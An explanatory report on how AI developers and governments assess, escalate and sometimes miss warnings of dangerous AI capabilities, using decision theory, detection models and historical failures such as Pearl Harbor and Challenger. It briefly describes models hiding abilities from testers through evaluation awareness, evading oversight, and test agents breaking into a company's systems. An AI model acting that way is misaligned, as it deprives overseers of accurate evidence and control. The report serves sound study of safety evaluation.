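# How warnings of dangerous AI capabilities are assessed and missed by developers and governments

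## What counts as a warning, and who has to act on it

AI developers and governments test advanced AI models for abilities that could help cause serious harm. A warning sign is an observation that raises the probability that a model has such an ability, will soon have it, or will use it without permission. It can be a test score, an odd entry in a log, or a customer's attempt to misuse the model. Some warning signs lead to stronger safeguards or a delayed release, but some have led to no action even though the danger was real.

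Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, call a capability dangerous when it increases a system's potential to cause mass harm. The harm may come through a malicious user, through a system whose goals conflict with people's, or through plain malfunction. Four capabilities recur in tests and policies, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set research priorities for all four in the Singapore Consensus, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries:

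- Cyberattack: finding flaws in software and writing the code that exploits them.
- Biological and chemical weapons: giving people, novices above all, help that brings them meaningfully closer to a working weapon.
- Automated AI research: doing the developer's own research and safety checks, until staff struggle to verify what the systems are doing.
- Acting outside human control: evading oversight, taking access that nobody granted, or hiding abilities from testers.

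Cyberattack capabilities have had the most visible effects so far. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The five steps

A warning changes what an organisation does only after five steps: a sign appears, someone detects it, someone interprets it, someone escalates it (passes it to a person with the authority to act), and that person decides what to do. The process can easily fail at any of these steps, as an invented case shows.

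A company is three weeks from releasing a model for programmers. In one internal test, the model has to fix a bug that crashes a mail server used by thousands of firms. While fixing it, the model works out that the bug is also an unreported security hole and writes a short program that exploits it to take over the server.

The sign appeared only because the task let the model use the ability. If the company had relied on multiple-choice questions about security, the model would have had the same ability, but nobody would have seen it. Elicitation is the testers' term for their effort to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, extra training and computing time. Weak elicitation produces a reassuring result. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can do the same if the model then performs below its ability.

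Next, someone has to notice the warning, which requires reading the full record of the run. The company's software marks the run as a pass because the crash is gone, and files it with forty thousand others. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, described the same gap to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). He said that checking whether an agent booked the right flight cannot reveal a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

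Suppose an engineer does read it. She then has to interpret it, and it may have a harmless explanation. The security hole may have been described in an obscure forum post in the training data, the model may have found it once in two hundred attempts, or the server version may be years out of date. She could check all of this in a couple of days. If she picks the most comfortable explanation without checking, perhaps because the last three scares came to nothing, she is discounting the sign, which means giving it less weight than the evidence supports.

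Suppose an evaluator checks a sign of dangerous cyber capability and it holds up. She sends two pages to her team lead, who condenses them into one line of a weekly summary: "cyber performance up, within expectations". The head of safety, who could hold the release, reads that line among thirty others and moves on, unaware of the warning even though the evaluator and the team lead both passed something upward.

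In the last version she goes to the head of safety herself. He understands the finding and takes it to the chief executive. Nine days remain before the release, and a rival's model is already on sale. The two of them can delay, restrict who gets the model, order more tests, or ship on schedule, in which case the warning has passed through every step without changing the release.

### Undetected, discounted or overridden

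The phrase "ignored the signs", often used in accounts of missed warnings, covers three different failures by a company or government. The sign may have gone unnoticed, as when nobody reads the log. Someone may have seen it and discounted it. Or the people in charge may have understood it but overridden it because a deadline, a competitor or a political aim mattered more to them.

Undetected, discounted and overridden warnings need different remedies. Better tests and closer monitoring help detect signs that would otherwise be missed. Independent review helps when people discount a warning, because a second reviewer is less attached to the reassuring explanation. These measures do little when decision-makers override a warning, because the evidence was already good enough. Preventing overrides requires changing who decides or the consequences they face for the decision.

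Any of three failures can stop a warning from reaching a developer's head of safety. The engineer who found the problem may have kept quiet because she thought it was minor, or because her manager had made it clear that the launch date was fixed. Or she may have had no way to reach the head of safety, in which case the warning counts as undetected for him.

It is even harder for outsiders to tell a discounted warning from an overridden one, because in both cases the release goes ahead on schedule. People who overrode a warning also have a reason to say later that the evidence looked weak. Documents written before the decision are the best guide, when they exist. An override is not necessarily a mistake, because a decision maker can accept a small, well-understood risk for a large benefit. The question is then whether the people who bear the risk would have agreed.

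### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real danger that did not lead to action in time. A false alarm is a warning followed by no real danger. For a given test, lowering the rate of one usually raises the rate of the other.

Suppose a developer scores 100 models on a hacking test, and ten of them are truly dangerous. The dangerous models tend to score higher, but the scores overlap because a harmless model sometimes scores high by chance, and a dangerous one sometimes scores low because the tester gave it poor tools. An alarm threshold of 70 points flags seven dangerous models and five harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 50 reduces the number of missed dangerous models from three to one, but raises the number of false alarms from five to 25. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a test that better separates dangerous models from harmless ones can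 reduce both.

These errors are much harder to count in real life than in the example. When a warning leads to action and no harm follows, observers may not be able to tell whether the action prevented harm or the warning was a false alarm. A miss can also stay hidden if nobody who wants to do damage happens to use the dangerous model.

### Evaluations, thresholds and frameworks

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, produced results on both. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best about 67%, which is a measure of capability. It also reported a tendency to answer most questions even when the models recognised a possible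 harmful use. Neither result directly measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have the model's help. To measure that, researchers have to compare how people perform with and without it.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. A company that sets the threshold before seeing evaluation results has less room to explain them away. For dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting thresholds in advance and evaluating models before release.

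A safety framework is a published policy that lists the capabilities a developer watches for, the thresholds, and the safeguards that each threshold requires. The developer writes the framework and can revise it.

### Who assesses, and with what power

Saeri and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts, who assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The panel judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. These are opinions about who ought to act, but the ability to act depends on access to the model and on legal power.

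Developers have nearly all the access to their models. They can watch a model during training, switch off its safeguards and read every log. In most places they also decide whether to release it, so all five steps can happen inside one company.

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, mainly tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It can examine unreleased models only if their developers agree. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An outside evaluator like METR can detect and interpret a warning sign, and can publish it if its agreement allows, but the company decides what to do about it.

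The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, also tests models before release with developers' agreement. It is publicly funded but has no statutory power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

Its American counterpart sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, that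 participation was voluntary, and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This access is valuable because testers learn little about whether a model can fulfil a dangerous request if it refuses.

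The centre's ability to pass on what it finds is less certain. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Outsiders cannot tell who is right while the findings stay unpublished.

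The wider American process has also not been fully disclosed. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The review covers only closed models, which their developers tightly control, and not models that anyone can download, according to an Axios report that AFP relayed in *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). But companies may face more pressure than "voluntary" suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That bill and two others before Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models.

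The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the group. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to a company only once its model is bound for the European market, so the office may learn late of a danger that arises during training or internal use.

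Organisations also have to pass warnings to one another, but the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or late action.

### Judging a warning after the event

Most knowledge of missed warnings comes from investigations that began after something had gone wrong. Investigators are then open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was after learning of it.

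*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups were also told that one of the outcomes had happened, which for most of these students was false. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all 24 such comparisons, stating an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

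Knowing the ending also changed which facts looked important. The account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One set of readers rated the relevance of this detail at 4.28 on a seven-point scale when given no ending, and at 5.78 when told the British had won. An investigator who knows how an incident ended may likewise pick out one log entry from thousands.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked a second set of students to answer as if they did not know it, knowing it still raised their estimate of its probability by 9.2 points. A third set had to guess the answers of other students who did not know, and the increase was 8.7 points. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they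 believed had happened. So what insiders recall after an incident is weaker evidence than what they wrote before it.

The size of hindsight bias is less settled than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Both failures came from studies that also looked at depressive symptoms, and they may not be independent. The original participants were students reading short texts, a very different setting from a formal inquiry. Still, guarding against the bias takes an investigator little effort, and ignoring it can lead to an accusation of incompetence over an ordinary surprise. Fischhoff also argues that some surprises are inevitable when information is limited, and that it is unfair and self-defeating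 to condemn the people who were surprised without improving the system they worked in.

A fair test of any past warning therefore considers what the people involved decided and what they could have known, including what they could have found out by checking. If criminals one day attack mail servers through the hole in the invented case, the engineer's log entry will look unmistakable, although it was one of forty thousand and had three innocent explanations. But two days of checks would have ruled those explanations out, and a company that skipped the checks cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody knew.

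## Theory: when a warning should lead to action

Two days of checking would have been a small burden for the company in the invented case. Delaying a release is a far larger one, and a developer has to decide whether to delay while the danger is still uncertain. Decision theory has a simple rule for such choices.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that may be dangerous. It can release the model now, or it can act, for example by holding the release back while it adds safeguards. Call the probability that the model is dangerous p, the loss that acting would avert L, and the cost of acting C. Releasing the model carries an expected loss of p times L. Acting costs C whether or not the model was dangerous. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

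pL > C

which is the same as saying that p is greater than C/L. If acting costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20, the developer should act whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%.

The rule assumes that someone can put numbers on p, L and C, with L and C in the same unit. It treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1, although many people would accept a certain loss of more than 1 to avoid that chance if the larger loss were a catastrophe nobody could recover from. It also allows only one choice between two options, while a real developer can order another test or release the model to a few customers first. L includes only the harm that acting prevents, so if the safeguards would stop half of a loss of 40, L is 20.

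### A worked example

If 5% of models like this one are dangerous, C is 1 and L is 20, then acting and releasing have the same expected loss, so a test can decide between them. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 are dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1%.

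After a positive result, releasing the model carries an expected loss of about 6, compared with a loss of 1 for acting, so the developer should act even though 70% of the alarms are false. After a negative result, the expected loss from releasing is about 0.2, and the developer should release. With this test, three alarms in a row would all be false about a third of the time, so a team that sees this happen has little reason to stop trusting the test.

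The same test is useless if the stakes are much lower or much higher. When L is less than about 3.4 times C, even a positive result does not justify acting. When L is more than about 86 times C, even a 1% chance of danger is too high, so a negative result is not enough to clear the model and the developer needs a better test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much testing is needed to justify releasing a model. Kaur's version of the rule counts the harm of a delay only when the model turns out to be safe, which lowers the 5% threshold in the example to 4.8%. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers danger and safety equally likely. Test results must then cut the odds of danger a hundredfold before release makes sense. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one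 prompt in 100, and an acceptable model does so half as often, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers. If the unsafe model's rate is one in 10,000, and the acceptable model's is still half that, the regulator needs 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

These figures assume certain rates of harmful answers and prompts that are independent of one another, which real prompts often aren't. Better elicitation can also strengthen the evidence, and Kaur's calculation supports spending more on it. In that calculation, one skilled attempt to break a model's safeguards that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones is worth about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000.

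Testers can measure a figure like "catches 80%" only by trying the test on a model that they know has the ability, and Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never publish the result. Evaluation awareness could make the true figure lower. If the test in the example really catches only 40% of dangerous models, a model that passes has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, roughly three times what the developer believes.

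The threshold for acting on a warning also has to change when the stakes change. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces this threshold to Chow's rule, a result from 1957 and 1970 on when a system should pass a case on instead of deciding it. The threshold depends on the waste from a false alarm and the harm from a missed danger, so an organisation that keeps the same threshold as its models spread into hospitals and power grids will end up with the wrong one.

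### When others bear the loss

So far, L has been the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A developer bears the cost of a delay, but if criminals use its model to shut down a hospital, most of the harm falls on patients. If the developer bears a tenth of the loss, its own L is 2 instead of 20, and its threshold for acting rises from 5% to 50%.

Now the test comes back positive. The developer correctly puts the chance of danger at 30%, but releases the model because it expects to lose 0.6 by releasing and 1 by acting. It has understood the warning and overridden it. The developer would have acted on this result only if it bore at least 17% of the loss.

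The test is also worth nothing to this developer, who would release the model whatever the result. For someone who bears the full loss, the test cuts the expected cost from 1 to about 0.34, so running it is worth up to about two-thirds of the cost of a delay. A company that bears little of the loss therefore has little reason of its own to pay for good tests.

The company has a reason to ask for more evidence, because a second positive result from a fully independent test would raise the probability of danger from 30% to 77%, which is above its threshold. Its demand for more proof can therefore be sincere even if it makes that demand because it would bear only a small share of the loss. The second result would raise the probability much less if the same team built both tests and they made the same mistakes, as such tests tend to do.

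The one-tenth share is invented, and real shares vary with the type of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have least reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, delayed, or hard to trace. Legal liability can raise a developer's share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of competing developers, finds that well-designed liability deters unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability alone leaves the public with most of a very large loss.

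### How competition raises the cost of acting

A month's delay costs a developer a month's income if it has no competitor, but if a rival is about to launch, the developer may also lose customers permanently. Suppose the cost C was 1 before the rival appeared, and the delay now carries a 25% chance of losing a contract worth 12. This adds an expected loss of 3, raising C to 4.

A developer that bore the whole loss would now act when the chance of danger was above 20%, so it would still hold back a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous. A developer that bore a tenth of the loss would release the model even if it were certain of the danger, because acting would cost 4 and avert a loss of at most 2.

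Most of the extra cost is private, because the contract goes to another company and society loses little when one developer waits. But competition can also reduce what waiting achieves. If the rival is likely to release an equally dangerous model within weeks, a delay averts less harm and L falls for everyone. This is the serious version of the argument that someone else will do it anyway, and some safety frameworks now allow for what competitors do. The argument holds only if the rival is close to release and no more careful than the developer, and a developer under pressure has an interest in believing both.

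*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three AI companies to estimate the effect of competition. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster work improves a company's chance of winning the market but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common limit on research chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

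Gan then asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce risk for a company to accept it. Impatience for income and the fact that much of the risk falls on other companies would, by themselves, lead a company to refuse the delay if it reduced accumulated monthly risk by less than 0.75 points. At racing speed, the companies in the model refuse it even when it would reduce that risk by 8.3 points. Gan attributes the difference to competition for the market.

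Gan's assumptions partly determine the size of that difference. Gan assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. If the chance is 25% instead, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, down from over 90%. The contest's share is even smaller if the shared risk is dealt with first. The calculation supports the claim that competition can outweigh a large danger, but not any particular figure for how much.

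*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the bleaker result that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a company waits. In Gan's model, companies do respond to danger, because each company's speed adds to the risk and slowing down reduces it. The two models differ on whether one company's restraint averts any harm, which is an empirical question rather than a mathematical one.

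*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from human participants. They chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and the researchers varied how large the risk to the player could become. Unsafe choices varied with the state of the race, but not with the level of risk or the players' own attitudes to it. If developers behave like this, a better estimate of p will change few decisions once a company is behind. But this was a stylised game in which the players bore the risk themselves and had no customers, regulators or colleagues to answer to.

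### How often to test

The rule pL > C applies to a model when it is tested, but abilities grow between tests. Suppose the measured ability doubles every four months, which is close to some recent measurements, and the developer tests every six months. Ability then grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A model that scores just below the dangerous level today could be at nearly three times that level by the next test.

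To be safe until the next test, the developer has to raise the alert when ability reaches 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the dangerous level. The remaining 65% is the safety buffer, which has to be larger if safeguards take time to put in place, because ability keeps growing while engineers build them.

| Months between tests | Alert level if safeguards are ready at once | Alert level if safeguards take two months |
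|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 3 | 59% | 42% |
| 6 | 35% | 25% |
| 12 | 13% | 9% |

*Alert levels as a share of the dangerous level, for an ability that doubles every four months.*

A developer that tests once a year would have to set its alert level at an eighth of the dangerous level, so it would interrupt its work for many models that are far from dangerous. Testing more often allows a smaller buffer between the two levels, which means fewer of these interruptions.

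The calculation assumes steady growth, an accurate test and a known dangerous level, and any of these assumptions can be wrong. If the doubling time falls from four months to three, ability grows fourfold in six months, and a model that scored just below the 35% alert level would be about 40% past the dangerous level at the next test. If a test captures only 80% of a model's true ability, the right alert level falls from 35% to 28%. Some abilities may also appear suddenly, which would make any buffer based on past growth unreliable.

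### A model of imperfect tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, study what happens when tests are imperfect and ability keeps rising. Their model has five main quantities:

- y is a level of danger, on a single scale that runs from 0 to 10 in their examples.
- yₜ is the AI system's true level at time t, which nobody can see directly.
- r(y) is test sensitivity, the rate at which the available tests detect a danger of level y.
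- ŷ is the estimate, meaning the highest level at which any test has found danger.
- y* is the threshold at which decision makers want to be warned.

Tests for dangers beyond the system's true level always come back negative, and tests below the threshold cannot reveal that the system has crossed it. So only the tests between y* and yₜ matter for the warning. If sensitivity is the same throughout that range, the chance that the crossing is still undetected is

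e^(−r × (yₜ − y*))

With r at 0.5 and a system two levels past the threshold, the chance is 37%. At four levels past, it is 14%.

Bova and colleagues use the model to study two kinds of failure, bias and lag. Bias is the gap between the estimated danger and the true danger. If the sensitivity, r, is constant, the gap settles at 1/r, so at a sensitivity of 0.5 the estimate trails the true danger by two levels. Lag is the time between danger crossing a threshold and the tests detecting it. In their first example, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one level per time step. A strong set of tests detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. A set with a quarter of that sensitivity takes 1.5 steps and has a just under 10% chance of never detecting it.

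Tests may be less sensitive at the top of the scale, for example because nobody has paid for harder ones. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weak set's chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to 40%. The strong set still misses it only about 10% of the time, because it has one well-tested level just above the threshold. When Bova and colleagues move the threshold above the point where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

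Testing only for the most severe dangers also works badly. The estimate then stays far too low until the system reaches the well-tested range, so decision makers see no upward trend that would prompt them to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers.

In the model, competition affects how much developers spend on testing. In one simulation, they pay for good tests early on, then cut spending as the rewards for a quick release grow. The estimate of the danger is accurate for a while and even improves, but it falls far below the true level just past the threshold, when people have had time to conclude that the danger is well understood.

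The model has no false positives, so a single detection proves the danger. In the worked example, by contrast, a positive result left a 70% chance of a false alarm. The model can describe how a danger goes undetected, but not how people weigh an ambiguous result. Bova and colleagues note that early warnings may be dismissed as false positives, especially near a deadline, and list this among the barriers to good testing, but they do not simulate it. Because the model uses a single scale, it also misses dangers that come from a combination of abilities.

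All the sensitivities in the model are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that they could not yet derive real sensitivities from this work. So the model can be used to advise on where to add tests, but not to estimate how often today's tests miss a danger.

### Harms that nobody has listed

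All the calculations so far assume that someone knows which harm to look for. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is often untrue for advanced AI. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how likely liver damage is, but knows what it looks like and how much harm it does. With AI, some of the worst events may be ones nobody has thought of. An analyst cannot assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of, so the probabilities of the events on the analyst's list don't add up to the total risk.

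Carpenter and colleagues add that people tend to treat the worst event on record as the worst that could happen. They call this the Lucretius problem, a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. An organisation with this habit will set L too low even if its tests are excellent.

A proposed remedy starts with one group writing detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have not happened, each with a place, a date and a chain of events. A separate group with experience in insurance estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. An agency publishes the scenario with the combined estimates, and the process starts again. The idea comes from a US government terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

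Separating the people who write scenarios from those who judge their probability is meant to protect against both panic and complacency. The writers can make a story as frightening as they like without affecting its estimated probability. A good scenario also identifies points at which somebody could have stopped the harm. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system for poisons that are cheap to make from common chemicals, and the request could prompt the authorities to check laboratory supplies. Such scenarios can give testers and monitoring teams new warning signs to look for.

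The case for trusting the resulting numbers is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who ignores imagined events underestimates the expected loss, but that follows almost directly from how they define such an analyst. They assume that the insurers' errors about damage average out to zero, and nobody can check this for an event that has never happened. If insurers consistently guess too low, more rounds of guessing won't correct them. The terrorism programme is evidence that insurers can do such an exercise, but it doesn't show that their answers are accurate.

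Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may keep producing variations on familiar disasters, that attackers may learn from what the writers publish, and that an AI system with harmful goals might choose actions nobody has described. They add that some events will stay off the list however long the process runs, and that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the rest. They say the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

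The decision rule can still work with an incomplete list of harms, because a rough answer is often enough. In the worked example, releasing would become the better choice only if the chance of danger after a positive result fell to about a sixth of the estimate. Harms missing from the list make the true L larger than the estimate, which strengthens the case for acting. The exception is when the delay itself causes unlisted harm, such as leaving hospitals without a tool that would have helped them find security holes.

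### One decision with several possible causes

Suppose a developer gets the positive result from the worked example and still releases the model on schedule. It may have put the chance of danger at 30% but stood to bear only a tenth of the loss. It may have stood to bear the whole loss but convinced itself the chance was only 3%. It may have judged the chance and its share of the loss correctly, while a rival's launch pushed the cost of delay above 6. Or the result may never have reached the person who decided. All four lead to the same release, and no calculation can show which one happened.

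Theory can't show that competition led a developer to release a system despite a warning just because it had a competitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all offset the pressure to cut corners, so the effect of competition has to be established in each setting. Distinguishing it from other explanations requires evidence from inside the organisation about how likely staff thought the danger was before the release, what they expected to lose from a delay, and who saw the test result.

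## Evidence from other fields: disasters and experiments on warnings

Official inquiries into some disasters outside AI obtained documents that the organisations' staff had written beforehand and questioned the people who read them. Historians and sociologists have used these records to work out why warnings failed.

### Pearl Harbor: true signals among false ones

When Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic and military moves. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) reconstructs what officials knew before the attack. Signs of the danger were scattered among several agencies and mixed with signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some of them, and secrecy rules kept others from people who needed them. Nobody had put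 the signs together, and the ones that look unmistakable today did not stand out then.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to the book, blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of watching for a few familiar dangers. In another passage, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he added that people tend to wait until they are certain it is time to act, and by then it is usually too late.

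Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, calculated what a careful analyst could have concluded before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. On 26 November, American stations picked up the last radio signals they attributed to Japan's aircraft carriers. Analysts reported "no indications of any movement", and naval intelligence concluded the carriers were still in home waters. But a fleet secretly approaching Hawaii would also have been silent, and two American commanders had written in March that a raiding force might arrive there without warning.

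The calculation starts with a 9.5% chance that Oahu is the carriers' next target, against 85.5% for Manila Bay in the Philippines, and updates these figures after every half-day of silence. Even on 6 December, the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week is only 2.5%. The best choice in the model is still to raise the alert on 2 December, five days before the attack, because Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the loss from a successful surprise attack would be 100,000 times the cost of an alert. Under the decision rule pL > C, any chance above one in 100,000 then justifies acting. If the loss were only 20 times the cost of an alert, a 2.5% chance would not be enough.

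Blum and Paté-Cornell found no document that recorded these costs, and they say they based the figures on their own sense of history. Their result supports the idea that a small probability can justify an alert, but it doesn't prove the commanders made an obvious mistake. A threshold of one in 100,000 would have kept the fleet on alert much of the time, and American forces had already gone on high alert several times in 1940 and 1941 without an attack.

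### The Phoenix memo: pieces that nobody put together

On 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools. He had noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending these schools. He made four recommendations, including that the FBI contact the schools and ask other intelligence agencies what they knew. Nobody had acted on any of them by 11 September, when al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

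The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information Prior to the September 11 Attacks* (2005) traces what happened to the memo. Williams marked it "routine" because he knew of no specific threat, and his office did not upload it until 27 July. The FBI's computer system did not notify the people listed on the memo. A clerk assigned it to an analyst, who thought it belonged to the unit that dealt with Bin Laden. On 7 August the analyst closed the task with the note "no action at this time, will reconvene on this issue".

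An analyst in the Bin Laden unit agreed to research the memo. Her unit had many other leads, several about imminent attacks, and she did not return to the memo before 11 September. Her acting chief approved her plan without seeing the memo. The head of the first analyst's unit never heard of it. He reviewed 30 to 45 documents a day and relied on seven analysts to tell him what mattered.

The people who read Williams's warning had reasons to doubt it. Many of the men he listed were under only preliminary investigation, and it was well known that Middle Eastern men trained at American flight schools, which were cheaper and better than most. A New York agent who worked on Bin Laden cases considered one suspect's link to Bin Laden "tenuous, at best". These doubts led the readers to discount the warning, and the managers never received it. Poor organisation contributed to both failures. In its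 *Recommendations and Conclusions*, the Inspector General's office found that the FBI had no effective programme for analysing intelligence.

Other parts of the government had other relevant information. In June, a CIA analyst attended a meeting with FBI investigators and did not mention that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a man with known links to terrorists, had an American visa. Mihdhar flew to New York on 4 July and became one of the hijackers. In August, the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. A supervisor there told an agent at headquarters that he wanted to prevent someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, but the agent dismissed the idea.

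The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, doubted that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. The Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* criticises the CIA's counterterrorism centre for never listing the signs that would precede an attack with aircraft, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. Moussaoui would have matched that sign, but the memo fitted it less well because Williams was worried about bombs and sabotage, and several of the students were learning engineering or maintenance.

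### Challenger: damage that became normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where the rubber seals, called O-rings, worked poorly in the cold that morning.

The engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and accepted the risk. When they found damage after later flights, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

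In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from what they expected as normal because nothing bad has followed. She argued that the managers and engineers were mostly following NASA's rules. Each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before, and the standard of safety fell without anyone choosing to lower it.

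On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended waiting until the rings were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight, 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that they did so against their own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer, which would mean they overrode the warning. In Vaughan's account, they came closer to discounting it, because years of accepted damage had made the evidence look weak to the people who had to judge it. A full public inquiry did not settle whether the managers overrode the warning or discounted it.

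### Whether such failures can be prevented

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that no reorganisation can end intelligence failures, because the evidence will always be ambiguous and reforms lose their effect. He put most of the blame on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts who overlook data.

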